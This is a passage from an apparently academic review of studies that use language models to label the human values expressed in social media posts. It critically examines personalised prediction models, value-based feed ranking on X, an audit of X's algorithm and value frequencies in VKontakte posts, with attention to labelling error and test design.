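Readers can therefore disagree even when one label would be correct for everyone. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists genuine disagreement, subjectivity and the plausibility of several answers as separate reasons why labels vary. When several answers are plausible, a label that includes all of them may be correct for everyone. The perspectivist claim that no label is correct for everyone is stronger when readers understand the definition and still rate the same value very differently, or when they reject each other's readings.

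Whether a model should predict each reader's judgement depends on what a researcher wants to know. A single label can't fully describe what different people see in a post, whatever causes their differences. But if the question is what the post expresses according to Schwartz's definitions, predicting each reader's misunderstandings doesn't help. Some researchers may only need to know which texts readers will disagree about. In a study of arguments, Homayounirad and colleagues found that training models to predict disagreement directly worked better than inferring it from predicted values.

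### How the personalised model works

Epstein and colleagues built a model to predict the values a particular person will see in a post. It starts with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's ratings, which are the same for every reader, and adjusts them using that person's answers to a short questionnaire.

To choose the questions, the team ran a pre-study with 51 people and applied principal component analysis to their disagreements. This method finds answers that vary together. For example, if people who see tradition in a Christmas message also tend to see caring in it, asking one of those questions largely removes the need to ask the other. The team selected 25 questions about 18 posts, choosing those that carried the most weight in the main patterns.

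Each calibration question pairs a post with a value. For example, "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" is paired once with novelty and once with hedonism. Several other posts are political or religious, including one about Republican primary voters and one whose author is proud of being "ULTRA MAGA". Epstein and colleagues say the questionnaire doesn't rely on sensitive personal attributes, but answers about such posts might still reveal a person's politics. Seven of the nineteen values have no question, including humility, one of the two values on which readers differed most.

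The team then trained nineteen random forests, one for each value. A random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Each tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the fine-tuned model rated a post above 2 for caring, and then whether the reader saw much hedonism in the post about the plates.

Each of the nineteen values has its own forest, which predicts a reader's rating of that value in a post, from 0 to 6. Its inputs are the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post for all nineteen values and the reader's 25 answers. The forests were trained on people's ratings of 3,000 posts. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.334 with individual readers' ratings, compared with 0.294 for the fine-tuned model.

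### What the gain proves

The forests predicted readers' ratings better than the fine-tuned model did, but this may not be because they had information about the reader. Epstein and colleagues report no comparison with forests trained without the calibration answers. They report that the forests used these answers, although the fine-tuned model's rating of the same value was usually the most important input. But using an input in training does not necessarily improve a forest's predictions for new posts.

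Forests without the answers might also have beaten the fine-tuned model. They would have learned from five times as many posts as the fine-tuned GPT-4o, including posts on which readers disagreed. They could have corrected mistakes that GPT-4o makes for all readers, for instance by using its rating of tolerance to improve its rating of universal concern.

The forests may also have corrected how the fine-tuned model used the scale. The model learned to give whole numbers, so many values probably tie at 0. A forest that averages its trees' predictions can give one value 0.2 and another 0.6. This ranks the tied values, and the ranking can match readers' ratings better simply because people see some values more often than others.

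Under the simple model of shared and personal parts, such general improvements could explain the whole gain. A model that knows nothing about individual readers could reach up to 0.45, well above 0.334. To reach 0.334, its correlation with the shared part would only have to rise from 0.66 to about 0.74.

Training the same forests with the questionnaires shuffled among readers would show how much of the gain comes from information about the readers.

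Even that information might have little to do with perspective. Someone who hurries through the survey and marks nearly every value will probably do so in both the questionnaire and the other ratings. The forests could learn this habit and predict the person's ratings better. People answered the questionnaire and rated their thirty posts in the same survey, so even tiredness that day could have affected both.

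Like the test of the fine-tuned model, this one held out posts rather than people. On average, each person had rated about 17 of the 3,000 training posts and about nine of the test posts, so the forests had learned from nearly everyone in the test. Few people would give the same 25 answers, so the answers could identify a person almost as well as a name. The forests may have learned how these particular people rate posts. Epstein and colleagues intended the questionnaire for a "cold start", in which the model has no other ratings from the person, but they didn't test it on new people.

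### Whether demographics are enough

Results can depend on whether a model is tested on new texts or new people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. When the model was tested on new texts rated by people from the training data, adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, and adding an ID number improved them much more. When it was tested on new people, neither addition improved predictions more than negligibly over using the text alone.

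Demographics improved predictions mainly for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test. Predictions for people with common combinations did not consistently improve. The model had apparently used the attributes to identify individuals and had learned little about how age or education affects the way people read a post.

An ID number is useless for a new person because it contains no information about them. Calibration answers are direct examples of how someone reads posts, so Epstein's forests might work better for new people than Orlikowski's models did, but only a test that holds out people could show this.

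Other studies also suggest that demographics are not enough to predict how an individual will label a text. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that individual differences on particular texts may explain more of the variation in labels than annotators' characteristics do. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with annotators on four datasets. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed with each other about the text. Demographic group was a weaker predictor.

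Demographics matter more for some tasks than for others. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which race helped predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content online also helped. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Similarly, in Epstein's results, people's own values predicted their ratings for eight values and age for only one, though political party predicted ratings for six.

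### Predicting values from a person's other labels

In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way someone reads a text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT) reveals how they read its values. Five computer science students labelled 50 comments for these four dimensions and for twenty values based on Schwartz's theory. The comments came from a survey in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices on energy policy. The students agreed on values barely more than chance (kappa = 0.014).

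The team then asked Llama 3.1 8B which values each student had seen in each comment. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five students.

| Information given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| The comment alone | 0.22 |
| The comment and the student's four SEAT labels for it | 0.24 |
| The same, plus the student's SEAT labels for 4 similar comments | 0.32 |
| The same, with 9 similar comments | 0.35 |
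| The same, with 14 similar comments | 0.33 |

With nine similar comments, the scores for individual students ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Labels for just one dimension, such as emotion, helped little or not at all.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.35 suggests that examples of a person's labelling are useful. But the examples also gave the model more comments from the same survey, and another student's labels might have helped just as much. Giving the model a different student's labels would test this.

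The student with the highest score was also the most familiar with labelling values. Dobrinoiu and colleagues suggest that this student may have labelled more systematically. If so, some of the disagreement among the students may have come from unfamiliarity with the values rather than from different perspectives.

Five students with similar backgrounds and 50 comments are also too few to show that the method works for people in general, or for social media posts. The method would be hard to use on a feed because, to predict which values a person will see in a post, the model needs that person's own labels for the post's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. The person therefore has to read and label each post first.

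## What value labels can support: feed ranking, audits and surveys of a population

Labels that are wrong for many posts, or for many readers, can still be accurate enough for some purposes. A feed that ranks posts by values works if the posts at the top are mostly labeled correctly. An audit compares the posts that an algorithm promotes with the rest, so errors that affect both groups equally have little effect on the comparison. A survey of how often a population expresses a value requires the total number of posts labeled with that value to be right, and none of the accuracy scores in the earlier sections guarantees that.

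### Ranking a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give users a slider for each of the nineteen values. Each slider sets a weight from −1 (less of this value) to 1 (more of it) and starts at 0. GPT-4o labels every post from 0 to 6 for each value, and a program multiplies each label by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × label₁ + weight₂ × label₂ + … + weight₁₉ × label₁₉

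The posts with the highest scores come first, and tied posts keep the order that X gave them.

Suppose a user wants more achievement (weight 1) and less dominance (weight −1). GPT-4o assigned the labels below to two real posts. In the first, a former Amazon vice-president explains how he won his promotions. The second praises a new Tesla computing cluster.

| Post | Achievement | Dominance | Score |
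|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions at Amazon | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Tesla computing cluster | 5 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The Tesla post ranks higher only because GPT-4o labeled the Amazon post as expressing some dominance. A reader who saw no dominance in the Amazon post would score it 6 and rank it first.

Underestimates and overestimates also affect a feed differently. The experiments below showed people the top 20 of about 200 to 270 posts. If GPT-4o misses one post about caring, another can usually take its place. But a post whose label is too high is more likely to reach the top 20, so overestimates make up a larger share of the posts a user sees than of the full pool.

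### Whether people recognise their own values in a feed

In March 2025, the team tested the method on 141 American X users. Each person filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and then compared two versions of their own "For You" feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value that the person held strongly. Without knowing how either feed was ordered, they chose the one they thought contained more content reflecting that value. Each person made four comparisons, each for a different value.

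In July 2025, 250 other people set the sliders themselves. The team let them change one to five sliders, or all nineteen, and then asked them to identify the feed that followed their settings. In a smaller check with 69 people, the team replaced X's order with a random one.

| Ranking | Compared with | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly held value (141 people) | X's order | 76.1% |
| One slider changed | X's order | 72.6% |
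| More than one slider changed | X's order | 61.5% |
| One slider available (32 people) | random order | 71.1% |
| All nineteen sliders available (37 people) | random order | 69.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. If people guess whenever they can't tell the feeds apart, 76.1% means they could tell them apart in about 52% of the trials. That share falls to 45% for one slider and 23% for several.

Recognition dropped when people changed a second slider but did not clearly keep falling after that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of thinking about several values at once. In the check against a random order, recognition was almost as good with all nineteen sliders as with one, which suggests another cause. X's order may already reflect some of what people want, which would make it harder to distinguish from a feed that combines many of their preferences. But the check was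 small, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the first experiment, people also recognized some values more often than others. They chose correctly in 89.7% of the trials for caring and 89.1% for universal concern, but in 62.0% for self-direction in action and 47.1% for interpersonal conformity. For humility they were correct in 86.7%, although GPT-4o and ordinary readers had barely agreed on which posts express it. The humility figure comes from 15 trials, and ranking only requires GPT-4o to find some clear cases.

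A low rate can have causes other than bad labels. X's own feeds already contained a lot of stimulation and hedonism, so ranking by either value changed them less. The team also tested a value even if only one post in the pool expressed it, in which case nearly all of the "value-ranked" feed would be tied posts in X's order.

Recognition above chance means that the labels contain some information, but not that most of them are right. Suppose a user sees caring in 4 of the 20 posts in X's order and in 10 of the 20 posts in the caring feed. The user will probably identify the caring feed correctly, even though they see no caring in half of its posts.

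People may also have used other clues. Ranking by values brings up posts that express more values in general, and these may look more serious than posts in the usual feed. A stricter test would compare a feed ranked by caring with one ranked by another value, such as achievement. If people still picked the right feed, the seriousness of the posts couldn't explain their choice.

The team found that the users' rankings had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. This isn't evidence that the labels are accurate either, because random labels would also give a correlation of about 0.

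### Why more posts remove some errors and not others

Audits and population surveys average labels over thousands of posts. This removes random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. If a labeller's errors on the 0 to 6 scale are typically 1.5 points, the error of the average is 1.5/√*n* for *n* posts:

- for 100 posts, 1.5/10 = 0.15 points
- for 10,000 posts, 1.5/100 = 0.015 points

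A systematic error goes in the same direction every time. If the labeller also rates stimulation 0.3 points too high on every post, the average is 0.3 points too high whether the sample has 100 posts or 10,000. In the larger sample, this error is twenty times the size of the random error.

A yes-or-no labeller can systematically overcount rare values even if it is accurate and equally likely to mislabel posts that express a value and posts that don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts express a value, and the labeller gets 5% of posts wrong in both groups. It misses 5 of the 100 but wrongly labels 45 of the other 900, so it reports 140 posts instead of 100. Labelling a million posts would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 14% instead of 10%.

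### An audit of X's algorithm

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used value labels to examine what X promotes. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feeds and the posts of the accounts they followed. The team tested which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in "For You", and compared the result with the values users said they held.

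An audit of X labelled posts with a fine-tuned and personalised model. It cites *Whose Values?* for the model's validation, which found a correlation of 0.334 between the model's ratings and those of individual readers. The audit found that X promoted posts expressing Conservation, especially conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. X also slightly promoted posts expressing Openness to Change, while posts expressing Self-Enhancement or Self-Transcendence were less likely to appear.

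The values in the posts of followed accounts had an average rank correlation of 0.302 with users' own values. The values that X promoted had a weak negative correlation of −0.150 with users' own values. For two of the nineteen values picked at random, X gives the bigger boost to the one that the user ranks lower about 55% of the time.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
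|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that X promoted, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, particularly Democrats, reply to posts to argue with them. X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may then show them more such posts. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of users' actions, and the team had labels for 961 actions by 149 people, so the labeled data probably include only about 65 replies. The team calls for a causal test.

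#### Which labelling errors the audit tolerates

The audit compares posts with other posts, so a labeller that exaggerates stimulation equally in every post doesn't distort the results. Random errors usually weaken the measured link between a value and promotion, so the real link may be stronger than the reported one.

The dangerous labelling errors are those related to something else that X promotes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are angry political posts, and X shows half of them but only a fifth of the other 900. A tenth of the posts in each group express tradition, which doesn't affect whether X shows them. The labeller is right about the 900 but labels 40 of the 100 angry posts with tradition instead of 10. X then shows 29% of the posts labelled with tradition and 22% of the rest, so it appears to favour tradition, although the difference arises because it promotes angry political posts.

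In the annotation study, Epstein and colleagues found that annotators disagreed with the consensus about equally on posts from "For You" and "Following" feeds (p = 0.8). This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model makes the same mistakes in both feeds.

Four combinations of the nineteen values account for 90% of the variation in the labels, and the main analysis uses these four. The nineteen values therefore provide less separate evidence than their number suggests, and the results for tradition and conformity to rules may not be independent of each other.

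#### Whether the promoted posts conflict with users' values

Another problem with this conclusion is that the labels don't show whether a post supports or opposes a value. Suppose a Democrat who cares little about tradition sees more posts that attack tradition. The audit would count these posts as a mismatch, even though the user may agree with them. The audit would need stance labels to show that the promoted posts conflict with what users believe.

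The correlation of 0.302 for followed accounts needs a baseline too. If most people rank caring high and dominance low, and the labeller assigns caring more often than dominance, then a typical user's values will correlate even with a stranger's feed. Comparing each user's values with posts from the accounts a stranger follows would show how much of the 0.302 reflects the user's own choices. Personalised labels could also raise the figure, since people tend to see some of their own values in what they read.

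Press coverage went beyond the results by describing the promoted posts in terms of disagreement and anger, which the labels don't measure. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes the posts as contradicting users' beliefs, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* calls them ragebait.

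Studies that don't depend on value labels partly support the audit. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked users which posts they preferred. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological feed, but they didn't prefer its choice of political posts, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a study by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues in which X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. Politically conservative posts often express tradition or security, so this fits the promotion of Conservation, though political conservatism and Conservation aren't the same category.

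### Value frequencies on VKontakte

Milkova and Rudnev used their classifier to estimate how often each of the ten original values appears in 1.1 million VKontakte posts. They ranked the values by frequency and compared the ranking with recent Russian surveys. Benevolence and self-direction are near the top in both, and power and conformity are near the bottom. But stimulation is near the top in the posts and near the bottom in the surveys, while the reverse is true of security.

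The two researchers suggest that people may not write most often about the values that matter most to them. This is plausible, since someone may care a lot about a safe home and a steady income but post about a trip or a concert. Labelling error could also cause the reversal, and the experts' labels allow a rough check of this.

In the round where experts judged one value at a time, most of the experts saw stimulation in 25 of 200 posts. GPT-4 found it in 58 when at least four of its five answers had to agree, so it overcounted stimulation by a factor of 2.3. The table divides the classifier's frequency for each value by the corresponding factor.

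| Value | Share of posts, according to the classifier | GPT-4's count divided by the experts' | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 42.7% | 2.6 | 16% |
| Benevolence | 30.1% | 1.5 | 21% |
| Stimulation | 23.5% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Hedonism | 12.8% | 1.1 | 12% |
| Universalism | 12.5% | 3.8 | 3% |
| Achievement | 12.3% | 1.2 | 10% |
| Security | 10.5% | 1.25 | 8% |
| Tradition | 10.2% | 1.05 | 10% |
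| Conformity | 8.9% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Power | 7.7% | 1.8 | 4% |

After the correction, the gap between stimulation and security shrinks from 13 percentage points to less than 2, so most of it could come from labelling error. This would fit GPT-4's drift towards Openness to Change. The correction also weakens one of the matches with the surveys, because conformity moves from second-last place to the middle. Since labelling errors can create or remove a match with a survey, a match does not prove that the labels are right.

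The corrected figures are not reliable estimates, because they rest on the assumption that the classifier overcounts each value as much as GPT-4 did in 200 posts, however common the value is. Another way to correct the figures is to use the rate of false alarms. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 17 of the 164 posts where most experts did not see security, or 10.4%. At that rate, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 10.5% of posts that the classifier labelled with security, and almost none would really express it. That is hard to believe, and probably means that the posts the experts labelled included more doubtful cases than VKontakte as a whole.

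Even perfect labels would not measure what Russians value. Users contributed a mean of 20.6 posts but a median of three, so a small number of users supplied most of the posts. The posts go back to 2007 and come only from public accounts, and the team collected them during a period of growing censorship. Some people will have left, made their accounts private or avoided certain subjects.

The values may also mean something different in posts than in surveys. Security often appeared with power (correlation 0.55), for example in posts that supported the president and the defence of the country. Someone who says in a survey that they want to live in safe surroundings may never write such a post.

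Separating these explanations would take two more steps. First, experts could label a random sample of the 1.1 million posts, which would show how much the classifier overcounts each value. With 1,000 posts, they could estimate a share of 10% to within about two percentage points, not counting error from disagreements among the experts. Second, researchers could give Schwartz's questionnaire to some of the users and compare their answers with their posts. Any reversal that remained would be a real difference between what these people value and what they write about.

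Changes over time are easier to measure than levels if the labeller's error rates stay the same. GPT-4 found stimulation in 84% of the posts where most experts saw it and in 21% of the others. If the true share rose by 10 percentage points, the labels would correctly show a rise but understate it, at about 6 points (10 × (0.84 − 0.21)). But the error rates may change with the topics people write about. If people began to write more about war and hardship, for instance, GPT-4 might find personal growth in more of their posts, and the labels would show a rise in Openness to Change that never happened.
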